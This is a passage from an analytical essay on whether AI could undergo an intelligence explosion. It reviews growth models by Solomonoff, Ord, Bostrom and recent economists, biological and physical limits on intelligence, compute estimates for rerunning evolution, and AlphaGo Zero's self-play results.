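Hutter traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines could reason from evidence. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gives a fuller model that includes money. Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, in units where the human community alone is 1. The variable *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

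dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 c

According to the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. The number 0.1733 is ln 2 divided by 4, because Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give

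dc/dt = 0.0867 (c² − 1) + R

The c² term produces runaway growth, as I² did before. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys artificial researchers equal to the whole human community, *c* becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. If *R* is 0.1, this takes about 11 years. If *R* is 0.01, it takes about 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as when *R* is 1, even though spending is a hundred times lower.

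Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid. He expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. His second equation is the weak point. In it, doubling the number of researchers always makes computing get cheaper twice as fast, however advanced the technology already is. That assumes Premise 5, and Thorstad's point about the research needed for each doubling of computer power counts against it.

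Improvements to AI arrive in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test each new system. Ord proves that such a process can reach an infinite level by a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the rounds can't keep shrinking, because each takes at least a week, say, then only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level stays finite.

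This rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be extremely fast. If improvements in the runaway equation arrive every six months, each adding half a year's growth at the rate set by the current level, the machines are at about level 6 at year 5, when the original equation gave infinity. They reach about 16,000 at seven and a half years and about 26 million at eight. Ord thinks that this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, is the default outcome if growth accelerates at all.

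He sketches how such an explosion might go. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Eventually the rounds can't get any shorter. If each round still brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off near some limit. In this scenario, Conclusion B is true only while the rounds are getting shorter, but the machines' lead keeps growing for some time after that.

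### Clocks and scales

A speed explosion might be invisible to the minds inside it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change. The gap exists only relative to people in the physical world. If the inhabitants could watch those people, they would see them getting slower, "but not dumber".

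The lead in Conclusion A is still real because it is a lead over those outsiders. A society that does a century of work in a year is ahead of one that does a year's work. But a lead in speed alone is easier to live with in one respect, because outsiders might still be able to follow what happens inside. Hutter points out that if the minds inside were not much more intelligent than people, outsiders could record what they did and watch it in slow motion, for as long as the recording equipment kept up.

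Results differ if the minds speed up but their surroundings do not. Each mind then has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects that thinking can achieve only so much with limited information. An AI scientist waiting for a crop to grow would be in this position, so such a limit would matter for Premise 4 wherever research depends on physical experiments.

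The choice of scale also matters. If the same machines and humans are measured by the logarithm of their level, the difference under steady gains never passes 2.3, though it grows without limit on the original scale. Compound growth becomes steady gains, while runaway growth still becomes infinite at year 5. Ord shows that growth that becomes infinite by a certain date on one scale also does so by that date on any other, provided that a system that grows without bound on either scale does so on both. Growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another.

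Some changes of scale can make a bounded quantity go to infinity. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. As the program approaches perfection, 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, although the program is still improving at the same steady rate. Ord makes the same point about the average time between a system's mistakes. This becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, even though it may still be unable to do other kinds. A graph heading for infinity is therefore evidence for Conclusion B only if its scale measures something that can really grow without limit.

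### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's formula, which Thorstad criticised, can be written as

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the design effort "optimisation power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, he calls the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself "crossover". After crossover, a more intelligent system puts more effort into improving itself.

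The guide notes that the formula is true by definition. The disagreement is only about how the two quantities change, and recalcitrance can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that the machines' effort is always 0.2 times their level. If recalcitrance stays at 1, their level grows at a compound rate of 20 percent a year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the level, the level rises by a steady 0.2 a year. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the level, so that it is 1/2 at level 2 and 1/3 at level 3, the level becomes infinite after five years. If recalcitrance becomes infinite near level 10, the level cannot rise past that point.

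In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) criticised Bostrom using a model in which effort and recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) both rise linearly with intelligence. Intelligence then grows linearly too, with no explosion. Benthall argued, plausibly, that recalcitrance would rise because a system finds the easy improvements first and has to search longer for the rest.

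Benthall's claim that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance is too strong. According to the guide, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from drugs that improve thinking, from better organisations and eventually from brain emulation. But Benthall was right to attack the assumption that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. The guide identifies this as an assumption that Bostrom's chapter uses without stating it.

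His second argument is that prediction is hard to self-improve. He lists four ways in which a system could get better at predicting:

- It could calculate more accurately, but it cannot do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better assumptions, but without new data it has no way of knowing which assumptions are better.
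- It could get more informative data, but for that it depends on the world outside.

This is a good argument against a machine becoming superintelligent by rewriting its own code in isolation, but it is much weaker when a company buys chips and collects data while its AI systems improve the code. It also doesn't establish how far today's systems are from the limits of accuracy and speed. If they are very far, they could improve a great deal before recalcitrance becomes prohibitive.

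### The loop from algorithms to capabilities and back

To make predictions, a model needs a value for how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. *Superintelligence 6* has a small example in which Google makes web search 10 percent faster. If its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 percent of their time, and Google's next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. Economists would describe this feedback with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Here a 10 percent improvement in search makes Google's work about 0.05 percent faster, so the elasticity is about 0.005, far too small to start an explosion.

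*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities to study when AI research would reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

The analysis begins with human researchers alone, using a model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. "Progress" here means the amount by which algorithmic efficiency rises each year. Better algorithms can make further progress easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. In the model, *s* is the percentage change in progress when existing algorithms are 1 percent better. The growth rate is progress divided by the level of efficiency, so it rises only if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises progress by more than 1 percent. Acceleration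 therefore requires *s* to be greater than 1. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips.

AI researchers add a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI makes more progress on algorithms. Let *q* be the percentage rise in capabilities from a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency, and let *p* be the percentage rise in progress from a 1 percent rise in capabilities. Going once round this loop, a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds p × q percent to progress. The two routes add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

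s + p × q > 1

For example, suppose *s* is 0.5, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8. The total is 0.9, and the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI becomes more useful in research and *p* rises to 1.2, the loop becomes slightly stronger. The total is then 1.1, and the growth rate rises as algorithms improve.

Growth is slower than exponential if the total is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and accelerating if it is above 1. Steady gains correspond to a total of 0, compound growth to a total of 1, and the runaway equation with I² to a total of 2. Using a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total for current AI research is below 1 but rising.

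They describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", which is fair for an explosion but misleading for Conclusion A. Suppose the total is 0.5 and machines again run the same process as humans, but ten times faster. Their level after *t* years is (1 + 0.1t)², while the humans' is (1 + 0.01t)². After 50 years the machines are at 36 and the humans at 2.25, a ratio of 16, which tends towards 100 over time. In general, if the total is a constant *E* below 1, the ratio tends towards 10 to the power 1/(1 − E), which is ten billion for *E* = 0.9. The difference grows without limit for every constant value of *E*, even a negative one. So Conclusion A can be true on either side of the threshold, if there is no ceiling and humans don't catch up by other means.

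More capable AI earns more money, which developers can spend on chips and data to strengthen the feedback. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model many such loops together and find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Growth could therefore become explosive with reinvested revenue even if the technological loop is too weak to make it so by itself. But this part of the feedback is slower, because chips take longer to build than software takes to copy.

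Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some research steps must wait for others, which these models leave out by assuming that enough researchers working at once can make progress at any speed. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them. Some AI experiments likewise depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they don't all try the same thing.

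So the methods for dividing up research have to improve as well. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the earlier condition still determines whether there is an explosion. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising. Trammell thinks an explosion is still probable, but that past growth rates cannot settle the question, because until now a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them.

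### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Elasticities can change, so acceleration can start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, and the parts it doesn't help with may soon limit overall progress.

Suppose that training a model has two stages, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI researchers can improve only the second. Cutting the second stage's computing power to a tenth raises overall efficiency about 1.8-fold, but cutting it to a hundredth raises efficiency only 1.98-fold. The unimproved first stage limits the total gain to a doubling. Growth can also stop because one component is already close to its limit. If a program runs at 50 percent of its chip's maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

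Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where results are easy to check. An AI system can quickly tell whether code runs faster, but it may need an expensive training run to tell whether a new neural network design is better.

Growth spurts make it hard to tell whether an explosion is under way. Ord argues that measuring an elasticity above 1 for a while cannot prove that growth will continue to infinity, and measuring one below 1 cannot rule it out, because the feedback may weaken or strengthen later. Even growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months would not be proof, because if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity.

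Only the abilities that help to improve algorithms feed back into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones doing so.

For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency *A* follows the runaway equation, starting at 1 and becoming infinite after five years, and broad ability equals 2 − 1/*A*. Broad ability also starts at 1, but each doubling of efficiency raises it by less than the one before. As a result, it rises by 0.2 a year and reaches 2 at year 5. The AI systems become extremely good at AI research but improve at a modest, steady pace at everything else.

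Whether broad ability accelerates depends on how the effect of algorithms on it changes as algorithms improve, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. If a 1 percent improvement in algorithms always raises broad ability by the same percentage, narrow and broad ability accelerate together. If the effect shrinks fast enough, only narrow ability accelerates. The effect might shrink because skills such as managing people or treating patients need data that better algorithms cannot supply. But a system that was superb only at AI research might invent a way of learning from much less data, which would quickly turn its narrow lead into a broad one.

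This possibility weakens a different part of the argument than diminishing returns do. Even if Premise 5 is true of AI research and Conclusion B is true of research skill, AI's lead over humans at most work could still grow only steadily.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches almost the same condition by borrowing the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. This is how many people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev similarly asks whether, when a new AI system is slightly better at research than expected, the next system's advantage will be bigger or smaller.

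reproduction number = (gain × closure) ÷ hardening

The gain is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, training and deployment into the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets more difficult. If the gain is 3, closure is 0.5 and hardening is 2, the reproduction number is 0.75, and each advantage fades. If the developer gets better at using AI's discoveries and closure rises to 0.8, the number becomes 1.2, and advantages grow even if the AI itself is no more capable.

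Burtsev notes that his threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Their condition can be rearranged as p × q > 1 − s, where the left side is the strength of the loop through AI and the right side is how much harder progress gets as algorithms improve. If capability in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the left side is his gain times closure, the right side is his hardening, and the two thresholds are identical.

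Burtsev mainly adds delay. However much research a developer does, an advantage can grow only when a new system arrives. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, an advantage can at most double every six months. More chips and staff bring growth closer to that limit but not past it, for much the same reason that Ord's minimum cycle prevents infinite growth.

In the basic model, adding chips and staff does not change the reproduction number, because progress speeds up but further progress also gets harder sooner, by the same factor. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has begun runaway self-improvement. Slow progress is also poor evidence against it, because a reproduction number just above 1 has little visible effect at first.

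Burtsev's simulations also show that feedback can matter a great deal even when the reproduction number always stays below 1. He chose settings in which AI without any feedback reaches human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback this weak brings human-level AI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22. Very strong feedback shortens the step from human level to superintelligence from 72 years to about five months. Burtsev picked values for the gain and the hardening, which nobody has measured, to show a range of outcomes and not to forecast dates. In all his basic simulations, the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 because he assumes a limit that gets harder and harder to approach. A new kind of AI design could move that limit and start another period of acceleration.

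Several developers can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also picks up 0.4 of the other's advantage through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. A 1 percent improvement at both then leads to a 1.1 percent improvement at both in the next round. Someone who took measurements inside only one laboratory would expect the advantage to fade, even though it would be growing across the industry.

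## What brains and evolution show about room above human intelligence

In the simple models, the machines' lead disappeared only when machines and humans shared a ceiling, and equations cannot show where such a ceiling would be. Premise 2 is that any such ceiling is well above the human level. Most of the evidence on this comes from biology.

### Limits on brains

Several constraints keep human brains small and slow, however useful more intelligence might be. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a review first drafted in 2016, lists some of them. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain cells use a lot of energy, so a body can support only so many. Signals travel slowly along neurons. As the number of neurons grows, wiring takes up more of the brain and leaves less room for computation. Ion channels, the tiny gates that control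 a neuron's electrical charge, are also unreliable.

Machines avoid most of the biological limits on brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and signals in optical fibre travel about two million times faster. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, enough to power 55 million brains. People also die, and their children have to learn to read from scratch, whereas a copy of a trained model starts with everything the original had learned. Wiring still limits machines, because moving data between chips takes time and energy.

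Evolution also did not select for the greatest possible human intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and extra intelligence can use more energy and delay maturity. When most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from the ability to learn. Selection can also get stuck with a design because every small change makes it worse, even if a large change would make it much better. Engineers can accept a temporarily worse machine while working towards a better one.

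Sotala argues that it would be an odd coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the largest head size that can fit through a human pelvis. But Sotala allows that the returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, while still outweighing the drawbacks.

Within the human range, achievement shows no sign of levelling off as intellectual ability rises. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people, whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997. About 1 percent of the general population hold a patent. Among the study's participants in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the bottom quarter and 7.5 percent of the top quarter held one, as did 19 percent of those selected as one in 10,000. These figures cannot separate the effects of ability from those of the schooling and encouragement that able children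 attract. They also cannot show what happens beyond the ability of the ablest people alive.

Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Sotala cites Yudkowsky's inference from this that large gains in intelligence do not always take exponentially more hardware, which counts against Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. But Yudkowsky also thinks that size alone cannot explain the difference in intelligence. Selection can enlarge a brain quickly, so if size had been enough, evolution from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence would probably have taken less time.

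### Whether people are already universal learners

Machines may surpass people without becoming different in kind. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a mind can improve itself without limit. He calls this level universality, by analogy with computers. Given enough time and memory, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can. If learning works the same way and people are already universal, machines could be faster than us and remember more, but we could in principle learn anything they understood.

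Hall gives arguments on both sides. Chimpanzees learn, but no chimpanzee will ever build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and humans are animals too, so we may face the same limit. By 2007, programs meant to improve themselves had all stalled. The best known, Eurisko, looked promising in the early 1980s but then stopped making progress. Such programs can also be expected to stall because a learner that learns quickly has to make assumptions about what it will find, and it does badly where they are wrong.

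However, evolution faced the same difficulty and still progressed beyond single-celled life. Hall finds the example of science most persuasive. A single scientist forgets things, grows old and may become less open to new ideas, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its basic ideas, including inborn ones such as the belief that the ground is at rest. He sees no upper bound on what the community can learn, although he suspects that the average person alone may fall slightly short of universality.

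The record of science is weaker evidence than Hall thinks, because people cannot list the ideas they are unable to have. But Premise 2 can be true even if he is right. Hall himself describes a human-level system running a thousand times faster than a person, which could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. People might eventually be able to understand all of that work, but they would still be decades behind. Universality would matter more for oversight, since people could in principle check any single piece of a machine's reasoning if they had the time.

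### Limits of prediction and of physics

The world's unpredictability might put a ceiling on intelligence. Sotala considers an argument that intelligence depends on prediction, and that small errors in a prediction grow until it is useless. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere twice as precisely then gives two more days of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times as precisely gives only about 20, so a vastly more intelligent forecaster would not be able to predict the weather much further ahead.

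Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His evidence is a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best of them, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. They had no secret information, and some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, but they considered more possible causes than most people do. People can usually simulate about three causes at once in their heads, while a computer model can handle thousands.

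This shows that most forecasters were well short of the limit, but not that the limit is far away in every field. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than ordinary newspaper readers'. If nobody can predict a country's politics 20 years ahead, machines will be no better at it than humans. They could still be much better at reacting to events once they happen, just as a strong chess player wins without foreseeing the whole game.

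Physics also limits computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A computer running on 20 watts, the power a brain uses, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If each operation erases a thousand bits, a computer using the same power as a brain could do at most about 7,000 times as many operations a second. A 1.1-gigawatt data centre also has 55 million times as much power as a brain.

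Conclusion A is false if "keeps growing" means forever, because finite energy and matter can support only finite computation. But AI's lead could grow so large before reaching that limit that the limit would make no practical difference to people.

### The width of the human range

Machines could get through the human range quickly or slowly, however much room there is above it. Yudkowsky has argued that they will do it very quickly. Scott Alexander explains why he found this convincing in his 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. A mouse's brain is enormously different from a chimpanzee's, while an average person's is almost the same as Einstein's, so the human range should be a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might get from an average person to Einstein in a day.

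Katja Grace, who also led the survey of AI researchers, thinks this inference is wrong. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because somebody has already done nearly all the design work. A car built from scratch lacks that design, so reaching two miles an hour doesn't mean it will soon go at hundreds. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a live one, yet AI surpassed dead brains years ago without then quickly surpassing living people.

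Her other argument concerns mutations. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If many of them affect the brain, the balance between the two processes determines how much people's intelligence varies. That amount would be the same whether the human brain were easy or almost impossible to improve on, so the variation is weak evidence of how hard it is to design something better.

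Grace's argument removes a reason to expect a quick passage, but does not show that the passage will be slow. For that, Scott Alexander turns to her data on chess, where programs took about 50 years to get from the worst human players to the best. He considers several explanations:

- Chess may be unnatural for brains. He imagines a girl with a powerful computer that runs only the game Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator is slow however fast the computer is. Good players may simply have found a way to use more of the machine underneath.
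- Machines may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, so that their average stays in the human range for a long time.
- The human range may really be wide. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least intelligent people might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200.

He finds that the third explanation fits best. Worryingly, if evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design is right.

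AI progress since 2023 fits the second explanation better. The gains in mathematics and on the Remote Labor Index show that AI can cross a large part of the human range in a single ability in a year or two. But for more than three years, AI systems have been better than most people at some things and worse at others.

That is much longer than a day and much less time than chess took. It also required much more hardware, since the computing power used for training grew fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. With a fixed amount of computing power, the machines would have spent longer in the human range.

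### The cost of rerunning evolution

Chalmers counted simulated evolution among the methods that people could extend to get past human-level intelligence. In principle, it requires only enough computing power, not an understanding of how minds work. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power it would take.

Shulman and Bostrom start with the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time and give each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. They multiply by ten to include all other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. They calculate that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The bottom of that range looks too low, because the simplest neuron model they mention takes about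 one operation a second, which would make the minimum 3 × 10⁴¹.

For her estimate, Cotra assumes that our typical ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm. She also assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any one time, that each performed 10⁴ operations a second, and that about 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons evolved.

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

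| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| A billion years of evolution (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's figure for evolution, 10⁴¹ operations, is 200 trillion times the figure for Grok 4. Even if the biggest training runs of 2026 were ten times larger than Grok 4's, they would fall short by a factor of 20 trillion. At fivefold growth a year, developers would get from Grok 4 to 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years, but nobody knows how to sustain that growth for so long. The largest data centre has the equivalent of 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and would need more than four trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

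Engineers, however, would not have to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten, but they have no good way of telling which. Cotra also thinks that smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness would help. She gives the evolution estimate a weight of only 10 percent in her overall forecast, as Sempere notes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022).

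Both estimates are also incomplete because they count what happens in nervous systems but not in bodies or the surroundings. Sempere objects to Cotra's figure for this reason. Simulating the ancient Earth in exact physical detail would take too much computation to be feasible, and robots evolving in the real world might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the best place to evolve intelligence is probably an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning, rather than a copy of nature. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that general intelligence would evolve in such an environment.

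Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a mentorship programme, try to set an upper bound from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They get 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations if they convert energy into computation at the efficiency of a human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ if they use the efficiency of a whole human body. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is not very reassuring. Brains using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would perform about 10⁴⁷ operations in a billion years, so these estimates must count only a tiny share of it.

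### Why our own existence is biased evidence

All these estimates cover one planet. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence here, engineers might have to simulate a vast number of planets to get the same result.

We cannot infer that intelligence is likely to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Even if it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who asks how likely this is will live on one of those planets and find that evolution succeeded there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

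Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms after heads but had only a 1 percent chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, so once you look, the two are equally likely.

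The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. In the example above, it multiplies the odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence and is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence either way on its own, so biologists have to look at the details.

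The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants became intelligent separately too. Humans could have existed without these other clever animals, so the selection effect cannot explain them. Their evolution suggests that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals is not extremely hard. But they all inherited something from the same wormlike ancestor, whose evolution may have taken a lot of luck, and none of them reached the human level.

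The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence requires several hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction *f* of the habitable lifetime is *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps 1.1 billion left, so *f* is about 0.8. The chance of finishing this early is about 21 percent for seven hard steps and about 1 percent for 20, so there were probably not many. Hard steps also tend to be spread out over time in this model, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

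But this limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the timing. Such a step would be irrelevant to an engineer who already has computers if it was the origin of life, but it could be a serious obstacle if it was the design of the first nervous systems.

The selection effect therefore weakens the claim that machines could reach human intelligence by rerunning evolution, but it is not evidence that the human level is close to a ceiling. Developers have found a route that takes far less computation, because today's models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as Cotra attributes to a person's first 32 years, but only a tiny fraction of her estimate for evolution. Learning from human text is less useful above the human level, since people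 have not written down the thoughts of anything more intelligent than themselves. To go much further, machines need some other source of improvement, such as practice that a computer can score.

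## Experiments in games and simulators

A machine can become better than any human teacher if it can practise and its attempts are scored reliably. Games meet both conditions, because one computer can run the player, the opponent and the board, and the rules determine who won. Results from games are the strongest evidence for Premise 4, that machines improve faster than humans do.

### Learning by self-play

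In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), learned Go this way. The program starts with the rules and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training then repeats four steps.

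1. Before each move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has not yet tried much. It favours the moves that it ends up exploring most.
2. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities get closer to the choices made after looking ahead, and its forecasts get closer to the actual results.
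4. The improved network guides the next batch of games.

The program improves because looking ahead turns a weak first guess into a better move. The network learns to make that better move as its first guess, so the next search starts from a better guess. Search still matters a great deal at the end of training. The strongest version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network picked moves without looking ahead. Self-play also gives the program an opponent that matches its own strength at every stage.

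After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although DeepMind had spent several months training the older program. AlphaGo Zero played 50,000 games about every 45 minutes, as many as a professional would play in 50 years at 1,000 games a year.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves, to find out whether human examples would have helped. This network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later chose some previously unknown ones instead.

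*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training.

| Program and game | Training time | Games of self-play | Result of a 100-game match |
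|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version, Go | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–40 against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

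AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. But only the method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and the chess copy could not play Go.

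The four-hour figure is also a little misleading. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. Most of the speed came from running many games at once, which is how machines usually gain speed in simulators.

### 250 years of play a day

Go and chess have an unusually simple structure. Both players see the whole board and take turns, and a game rarely lasts more than a few hundred moves. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map they can only partly see. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions.

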